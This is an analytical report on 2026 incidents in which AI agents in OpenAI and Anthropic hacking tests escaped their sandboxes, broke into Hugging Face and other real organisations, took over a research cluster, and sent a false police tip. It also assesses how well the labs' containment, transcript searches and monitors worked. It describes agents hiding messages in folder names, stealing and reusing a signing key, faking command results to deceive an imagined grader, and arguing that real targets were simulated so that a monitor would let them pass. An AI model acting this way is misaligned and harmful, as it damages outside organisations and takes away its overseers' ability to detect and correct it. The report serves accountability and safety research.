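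### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it around September 28, and its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. He pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026).

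OpenAI fired the engineer and said that "at this time" it had no indications that he had inappropriately accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) carries the statement, which came with no account of the search behind it. The careful wording leaves room for a later correction and covers only the engineer, not whether anyone else was involved.

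The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, so a search of his activity would have to go back about 15 months and distinguish inappropriate access from the access his job allowed. The statement would have been much stronger if OpenAI had said that his account could never read the weights and that its logs covered his whole employment. If his job did give him access, "no indications" could mean only that nothing he did looked unusual.

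The physical evidence concerns conversations more than weights. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that, besides the recorder behind the television, the engineer allegedly left a bag containing a second one in another room. OpenAI says in the article that it has evidence he planned to place more devices around the office. Seizing the two recorders stops them from recording, but establishing that there were no others would take a search of every room. The recordings could indirectly put the weights at risk if an executive had discussed where OpenAI keeps them or who can access them. OpenAI could reduce that risk by changing any access arrangements discussed in the room while the recorder was there, without waiting for anyone to decrypt it.

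## OpenAI, July 2026: tests resumed and the agents got out again

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had taken over one of OpenAI's servers two weeks earlier. OpenAI noticed, rebuilt the server and restarted its tests on July 7. Early on July 8, the agents were on the internet again. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes these events in enough detail to compare what responders knew with what they decided. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account of the week from July 7 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which they carried out for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

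The agents were copies of OpenAI models taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. To install software, agents could use an internal package server that fetched programs from the internet and stored them, so every agent could reach a machine with internet access. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, caused less of it.

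| 2026 (UTC) | OpenAI | The agents |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and the internet | Leave each other notes on the package server and reach the internet through it |
| June 26–27 | Receives an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Gain administrator rights on the server |
| July 5–6 | Opens an incident and rebuilds the server | Fail in three attempts to reach outside addresses |
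| July 7–8 | Restarts its cyber tests | Regain internet access and build a new message board |
| July 11–13 | | Break into Hugging Face; steal the package server's signing key |
| July 19 | Receives an alert and begins stopping the test | Regain administrator rights and take over a research cluster |
| July 20 | Blocks the test and discovers its link to Hugging Face | |
| July 23–29 | Shuts down the research model and its relatives | |

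### The alert of June 27

A security monitor raised the alert after it detected scanning on OpenAI's research network. According to the technical report, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package server to exchange messages and get into other systems, and the responders let the test continue.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. In a test of hacking skill, a model that scans a network is doing roughly what the test requires, so the alert may have looked like normal traffic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the technical report for leaving out employees' reasoning. That omission matters here because the remedy depends on the reason. The staff may have thought the agents harmless, lacked the authority to stop an expensive run, or not known that the agents had administrator rights.

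OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter account published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

### The repair of July 5 and 6

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the package server until it stopped working. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised account, unfamiliar plugins and changed settings, and realised that someone had gained administrator control. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a clean replacement running about five and a half hours after opening the incident.

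They also removed the shared login that had given the agents initial access, blocked the faulty function that had raised that access to administrator rights, and restricted the requests that agents could send. On July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software.

OpenAI's repair would have been a good response to an ordinary break-in. OpenAI replaced the server straight away, whereas Barracuda had first tried to clean its customers' compromised devices. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on July 6, which was some sign that the repair had worked. OpenAI lists these failures in its timeline but does not say whether anyone knew of them when it approved the restart.

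That approval amounted to an internal all-clear. The activity had stopped because OpenAI had paused the tests and switched off the old server. Responders had also closed the route to administrator rights. But they had investigated the incident as a compromised server, when it also included the agents' behaviour over the previous two months. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Other employees had seen the board in late May and, if the technical report describes what responders understood at the time, again on June 27. Their warning had not reached the people making the decision, much as LastPass's October alarm took 18 days to reach its security team.

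### Why the repair wasn't enough

The agents still had a reason to break out, because the restarted test gave them the same tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those are impossible because the flaw the agent is supposed to use does not lead to the answer. The research model rarely gave up, and the longer it worked on such a task, the more likely it was to look for a way around the rules. OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the July message board came from those 198.

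The agents had also learned to look for one another. The rebuild erased their old messages, but OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board and internet access were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply as training went on. New agents could therefore rebuild the board without having read the old one, and on July 8 they did, this time by hiding messages in folder names.

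Finally, the package server still connected the sandboxes to the internet. Responders had blocked the known ways of misusing that connection, but the agents found another. They first succeeded at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, about three hours after the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began.

The three failed attempts on July 6 could not have ruled this out. An escape method that works 60 per cent of the time will still fail three times in a row about one time in 16. The attempts also provided no evidence about methods the agents had not yet tried. OpenAI needed to know how likely it was that *none* of the agents it was about to launch would find a new way out. Wijk and colleagues report that it launched at least tens of thousands.

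If each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding an escape route and they search independently, the chance that none finds one is about one in 22,000. For a 95 per cent chance of no escape, each agent's chance would have to be below about one in 195,000. By the rule of three, a lab would need nearly 600,000 runs without an escape to show that. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so their searches are not fully independent and the true odds are less extreme. But if the agents can leave each other messages, one that finds a route can share it with the rest.

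OpenAI could not realistically have made the restart safe through testing. It could have removed the package server's internet connection for hacking tests, which would have protected against escape methods nobody had thought of. Responders could probably also have found the message board in the storage they had preserved. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run them on these tests.

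### Eleven days without detection

Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They then uploaded datasets that caused the company's servers to disclose files and, later, to run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

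OpenAI knew none of this. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 on July 19, a monitor flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took over the machine that ran the package server and gained administrator control of the surrounding cluster. OpenAI has since started to build tools that can stop a test everywhere at once, which would shorten this gap.

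The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack.

### A key left on the server

The agents that regained administrator rights on July 19 were copies of a different model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, and they were in a separate test run. They used something the earlier agents had left behind.

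On July 13 the earlier agents had stolen the package server's signing key. The server uses this key to mark administrators' digital passes as genuine, so anyone who has the key can make a pass that the server will accept. Agents had left an encrypted copy of the key in server storage that anyone with access to the server could read. The means to decrypt it and the code for making passes were stored next to it. On July 19 the other model's agents found all of this and made themselves administrators.

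The leftover key restarted the incident through agents that had taken no part in the theft, much as an Ebola survivor who still carries the virus can restart an outbreak. Shutting down the first model on July 14 would not have prevented the second escape, and neither would deleting every account its agents had created. A responder watching for signs of the original attack would have seen it end on July 13.

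The remedy is to replace every key an intruder might have copied, a step LastPass missed. Cleaning the server's storage would not have been enough, because OpenAI found that agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site. A lab should also search everywhere the agents could write. These agents left material for one another where others could find it, whereas human intruders usually try to hide what they leave behind.

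### The second containment

On July 20 OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. It also cut off outbound network access from research sandboxes, completely at first, and eventually removed the package server from that environment. These measures were much stronger than those of July 6 because most did not depend on guessing which flaw the agents would use next.

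Finding every copy of the models took longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On July 28, OpenAI said publicly that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day, staff identified one more little-used checkpoint from the same family and shut it down.

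The public statement was about one model, so it may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed that a closely related model was still available. Staff probably missed the checkpoint because it had little traffic, and a search that starts from current activity finds the busiest models first. A lab could instead start from a list of every checkpoint and derived model and account for each one, including those nobody is using. This works only if the lab kept the list before the incident.

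OpenAI also said on July 28 that it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. By then it knew that agents had taken control of one of its own clusters. Its July 21 statement mentioned that agents had moved through its research environment, but a fuller account of the July 19 takeover came only in August. OpenAI did not say whether the July 28 statement covered its own systems or only those of other companies. The statement is much easier to defend if it excluded OpenAI's own.

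Locking away the research model kept its tendencies from causing more harm but did not change them. GPT-5.6 Sol remained publicly available, with safeguards that OpenAI had left out of the test. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its public product could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not name the model it tested, and customers would also need to know the starting rate. If a model attacks infrastructure in one run in ten, a 100-fold reduction would still leave attacks in one run in 1,000.

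OpenAI also calculated that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But it had used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind. Employees of METR and Redwood later spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

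A change to the rules for responders may help more. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the test kept running because nobody had decided to stop it. If OpenAI had classed that alert among the most severe, the new rule would have required staff to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

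### Hugging Face's statement and what came later

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, came closer to making the four claims separately. The company said it had closed the entry routes, removed the attacker's foothold and rebuilt the affected machines. It had found that the attacker accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

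Hugging Face's claim that the attacker was out has unusually good support, because Wijk and colleagues could check it against the attackers' own records. In transcripts from July 13, agents noted that their Hugging Face credentials no longer worked. But a large share of the agents had already stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, before Hugging Face cut them off, for reasons the investigators could not determine. If Hugging Face had judged its success by the drop in activity alone, it would have overestimated the effect of its own measures.

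Hugging Face revised its account of how the agents got in. On July 16 it described two flaws that let a malicious dataset run code. On July 27 it published a longer technical account, which, according to the security company Elastic, clarified that one flaw had let the agents read files and the other had let them run code. This matters for an all-clear because blocking outsiders from running code does not necessarily stop them from reading passwords. Nothing suggests that Hugging Face left the file-reading flaw open, but readers could not have learned from the original description that the company had closed it.

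The scope also turned out to be wider. OpenAI's technical report lists four private code repositories, credentials for databases and internal messaging, and dozens of keys for other companies' services. The agents had also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Hugging Face had said on July 16 that its assessment of customer data was unfinished, so it did not have to withdraw an earlier claim about that data.

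Hugging Face did not claim that a recurrence was unlikely, and it could not have justified that claim. On July 16 it did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not begin to stop the test until three days later.

Both companies edited their accounts as they learned more. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure if each correction is dated, because readers can then see what a company knew at the time. Because OpenAI dated its updates, readers can compare its July 28 statement with the checkpoint that staff found on July 29.

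### What the outside investigators could see

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had been calling for outside investigations of serious AI incidents. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues two days on its premises at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, for six days in total, and they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and the main message board.

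The investigators needed the extra visits because their first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test the set's coverage, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

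With the larger set, the investigators identified the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. A result this good would be unlikely if more than about 5 per cent of messages came from agents missing from the set. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Any lab could use this method, which needs only two records of the same events made in different ways. The method cannot estimate what is missing from both records, such as messages that agents exchanged on other services.

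Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. This used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

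### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained false entries that agents had created deliberately. Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for cheating, but the agents believed that an automated grader would read them and reject answers obtained that way. In trying to deceive this imaginary grader, they learned to interfere with the software that carried out their commands. An agent could then appear to run one command while another ran in its place, or receive a false result.

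All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, such as a command that should have returned one word and returned another. They found no case of an agent using the technique to hide something important, and no evidence that agents had changed earlier entries. They argue that if agents had progressed to undetectable falsification, some half-successful attempts should have turned up. This is reasonable, but it depends on their ability to spot those attempts. Their first search for deception missed all the falsified commands. A later search designed to find them still missed some that the investigators knew about, so 7 per cent is a minimum.

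OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this finding, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI meant that the logs accurately recorded whatever the software returned, because the investigators' finding was that the software had sometimes returned something false. A lab should protect its traffic records against later changes, but this protection doesn't help if the information is already wrong when it reaches the log.

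This limits what any lab can conclude from transcripts, including Anthropic, which reviewed its own transcripts after the OpenAI incident. If an agent has hidden an action from its transcript, rereading the transcript will not reveal it. A lab also needs a record made outside the sandbox, such as a log of the agent's network traffic, and it needs to keep agents out of the system that produces that record. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool on July 19. In an October post, METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

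### The dispute over METR's terms

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as July 7 to July 13, which is close to what the investigators covered in practice, since they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. They could not examine the takeover of July 19, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its plans to prevent a repeat, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of its scope and terms.

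Critics objected strongly in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong. One complained that the investigators could not investigate the other times agents had compromised OpenAI's systems. Another argued that the investigators should have withdrawn if OpenAI would not let them see how the agents' cooperation had begun. A third wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. This commenter still praised the investigators' work and criticized only OpenAI.

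Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of the criticism. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment apart from the computing credit. They add that OpenAI answered their questions, provided more data when asked and let them return. OpenAI explained the dates by saying that agents first gained administrator rights on June 26 and made their last significant attack on Hugging Face on July 13.

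The investigators' best defence is what they found on the third visit. If they had left after two days, as originally agreed, they would have based their report on less than a third of the activity and not known that agents had falsified transcripts. Their persistence and OpenAI's decision to let them back in made the report much better. But they could return only because OpenAI invited them, which supports the critics' argument that such access should not depend on the company under investigation.

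In judging an all-clear, the dates the report covers matter more than OpenAI's power to edit it. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. It cannot show whether OpenAI had good reason to restart the tests on July 7, or whether the second containment removed everything the agents had left behind. On those questions, the public has OpenAI's own account. Outside advisers helped check it, but OpenAI published the findings itself.

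## Anthropic's transcript search: the fourth incident

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own records. On July 23 it began to review 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude, its family of models, might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It disclosed them on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Forty-one days later, Anthropic reported a fourth case that the review had missed.

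The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environments. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's application.

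In July, Anthropic wrote that its post reflected its "current understanding" and promised to update it. It never claimed that there were only three cases, but a reader could easily have assumed that a review of 141,006 runs was complete. By September 9, the count had risen to four, the earliest known case dated from January instead of April, and Anthropic no longer regarded the break-ins as mainly an operational failure.

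### How the July search missed a case

Anthropic later explained that in July it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for an independent investigation by METR.

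One of those transcripts, from January 2026, recorded a break-in by an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from doing so, and its seven later attempts also failed. It then found a way onto the internet and got into an outside organisation's machine, where it used a password from a file to gain administrator access and read one person's personal information.

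Anthropic missed the January case because its search of 141,006 transcripts did not cover it. Rereading those transcripts would not have helped, just as better laboratories could not have found polio in the parts of Borno that nobody visited. The gap came to light only because METR needed a full set of transcripts. A lab can look for such gaps deliberately by comparing the transcripts it has searched with a separate record of the tests it has run, such as its bills for computing time.

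Nobody outside Anthropic had reported a break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed that Claude had broken in. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run its own automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had finished. The January break-in went undetected for about seven months.

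### 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many tests unrelated to hacking. They also included records of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and logs from the helper agents that models start. A filter for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people more than 750 working years at ten minutes each.

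The wider search found the same four incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". How much this proves depends on the search's sensitivity, which Anthropic could estimate with a short version of the scenario tree used for polio:

*S* = coverage × chance that the filter flags the case × chance that the reviewer recognises it

Anthropic gave no figure for any of the three, but its description of the search offers some guidance.

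**Coverage.** Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, but the completeness of the search is hard to judge without the total number in which a break-in could have happened. Anthropic searched "many" of its tests unrelated to hacking, which may not be all of them. The search may also have missed tests run by other organisations. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its own hacking test of Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic does not list this case among those found by the wider search. Either the 481 million transcripts did not include AISI's, or Anthropic left the case out because it was studying that case separately.

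The filter may well be the most reliable part of the search, because a model can hardly break into a company over the internet without an address appearing somewhere in its transcript. But coding transcripts are full of web addresses, so a filter that passes only 1.9 per cent of transcripts probably requires more than one address, and a stricter rule misses more break-ins. The filter is poorly suited to break-ins within a lab's own network, such as the OpenAI agents' takeover of a research cluster on July 19, because these may not involve a public address. It would also miss any action an agent kept out of its transcript, although Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

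Claude's success rate as a reviewer is the hardest to guess. The runs with break-ins each contained between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and in a hacking test the reviewer has to distinguish an attack on a real company from an attack on a fictional one. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, staff would have had 9,200 false alarms to check, and people who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic had already seen something similar in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' correct warnings about faulty training tasks.

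Suppose the search covered 95 per cent of the relevant transcripts, the filter flags 98 per cent of break-ins, and Claude recognises 80 per cent of the break-ins it reviews. The search's sensitivity is then 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8, or 74 per cent, so it would miss about one break-in in four. The three assumed rates are invented and fairly generous.

### Four out of four

The best published evidence of the search's sensitivity is that it found all four known incidents again. A search with sensitivity *S* finds all four with probability *S*⁴. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the sensitivity of only about 47 per cent.

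The table gives the chance that the search would have missed every hidden case, if there were one, two or three of them.

| Sensitivity | One hidden case | Two hidden cases | Three hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (lower bound) | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| 74% (invented example) | 26% | 7% | 2% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

At the lower bound, the search would probably have missed a single further break-in but would probably have found at least one of three. The table also assumes that the search misses each case independently, which would be wrong if all the hidden cases were in one set of transcripts that nobody searched.

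Even 47 per cent is too high if Anthropic built the wider search around the cases it already knew. Its engineers had all four transcripts before they began. If they adjusted the filter and the reviewer's instructions until both caught those four, which would have been sensible, the search was certain to find them again, and that result doesn't show whether it would find other cases.

The four incidents were also very similar. All of them happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, after Claude had been told in a prompt that it had no internet access. If a search that finds one of them would always find the others, they count as a single test, and the lower bound falls to 5 per cent. Counting the seven runs instead of the four incidents would raise it to 65 per cent, but in four of those runs Claude was attempting the same exercise and attacked the same company.

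Planted cases would give a better estimate if they covered different models, tasks and test environments and came from staff who had not worked on the search. If the search found all of 29 planted cases, the lower bound would rise to 90 per cent. If it found all of 59, the bound would rise to 95 per cent. Anthropic has since built simulations of the break-ins to test its newer models, so it already has suitable transcripts.

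Random checks would be much less useful here than they were at OpenAI, where Wijk and colleagues were looking for something common and used them to discover that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. Anthropic's seven runs amount to one in 69 million transcripts. By the rule of three, staff would have to read about 200 million unflagged transcripts without finding a break-in to rule out a rate that low. It would be more practical to carefully review all the tests that most resemble the known cases.

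### Tests of the monitors

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The table shows how much of each transcript the monitors flagged or would have blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop customers from hacking | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
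| Claude Code's automatic mode, which blocks dangerous actions | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged only because the model wrote about the harm |

The customer classifiers did best, but they would be little help in searching transcripts of hacking tests because they also flag the hacking that the tests require. Anthropic therefore leaves them off during such tests.

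Most importantly for the search, Anthropic concluded that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor therefore classed its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the prompts, commands and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

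The reasoning helped the monitor catch the incident involving the internal research model. The monitor flagged none of the prompts, commands or results, and would probably have missed the incident if the model had not eventually noticed the harm and written about it. Removing the reasoning from every transcript would therefore fix one failure but cause another. A lab could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and follow up an alarm from either run.

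The same weakness could have affected the wider search, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts and could have accepted another model's claim that its targets were simulated. Claude recognised the Mythos 5 case, but that was one of the four Anthropic already knew about. A much harder test would be to plant a case in which the model argues persuasively that a real company is part of the exercise.

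Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its tests. When they detect a model that is aggressively probing the limits of its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, they block the command before it runs, end the task and alert a person. This is an improvement on reading a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it supports a claim that a similar break-in is less likely to recur. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, tested its new monitors on the incidents that had prompted them, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of break-in. It also doesn't show whether earlier cases remain undiscovered.

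### What counts as a case

The September statement ruled out only cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later, on October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious ones. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It had also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

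Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact and were "significantly less severe" than the four break-ins. It also cut off live web access for its internal tests, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

These disclosures do not contradict the September statement, but they show how much its meaning depends on the severity threshold. Running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw is close to what most people would call a break-in. Anthropic may have had good reasons to class it as minor, and it withheld details partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. But someone who read only the September statement could have concluded that Claude had done nothing else of the kind.

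On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to officers.

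Anthropic itself discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). If so, the discovery came after September 9, by which time Anthropic had already published the results of its wider search. A run that visits live web pages is full of web addresses, so the filter should have flagged this run if it was among the 481 million transcripts. It may not have been among them, or Claude may have reviewed it and either missed the false tip or not classed it as severe. Each explanation would need a different fix, and the search could have worked as intended only if Claude noticed the tip but didn't class it as severe.

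The largest figure comes from Axios, where Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources and covered both companies. It included failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. It is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had overlooked another serious break-in, but it gives some idea of how many cases fall below the threshold.

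| What counts as a case | What is known |
|---|---|
| A break-in to a real organisation during Anthropic's own tests | Four incidents, in seven runs |
| Any unsanctioned action with effects on real people or organisations in a hacking test | Also nine of AISI's 43 runs |
| Any unintended action on a real website or server | Also the cases of October 9, including the false tip |
| Any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic | Tens of thousands, at OpenAI and Anthropic together |

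A lab that says it has found "no other cases" should say which of these it means. It should also set the threshold before the search, since a lab that sets it afterwards can place it just above the most serious new case. Publishing the number of cases below the threshold, even without details, would show readers how much the conclusion depends on it.

### METR's access

Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, whereas OpenAI had limited METR's investigation to dates OpenAI chose. METR can also talk to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. The two sides can agree to extend the initial eight-week term, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

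This access would allow METR to check the search as well as the incidents. METR could ask for a list of all the tests Anthropic has run, compare it with the transcripts Anthropic searched, and plant its own cases to see whether the search finds them. An eight-week term that began on the day of the announcement would have ended on November 4. No METR report on the four incidents was publicly known by early December.

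METR did publish two other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but asked for only minor changes. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

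If a report on the incidents had similar redactions, the public would have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence the public could not see. But the results of a test with planted cases would be of little use to a competitor, so Anthropic could let METR publish how many cases it planted, how varied they were and how many the search found, even if the transcripts had to stay confidential.

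## Claude Mythos 5 and its successors: testing whether a behaviour is gone

When Anthropic disclosed the fourth break-in on September 9, 2026, it also withdrew its explanation of the first three. In July, it had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic had told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. On August 31, Anthropic cited two faults in the models themselves as further causes, and the September assessment is mostly about these. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

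A lab can credibly claim to have removed the cause of an incident only if it has explained the incident correctly. Anthropic closed the open connection, which removed the cause if the connection was responsible for the break-ins. But if a tendency in the models caused them, closing the connection removed only one opportunity to act on it. Evidence against the July explanation came within five days, when AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in AISI's own test. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so a faulty setup could not explain that case.

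### Rerunning the transcripts with different evidence

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic now regrets basing strong claims in July about what Claude believed on what Claude said. To test whether the model could recognise the evidence against a simulation, staff showed each result it had received during the incident, without context, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled a result as real only three times (1 per cent).

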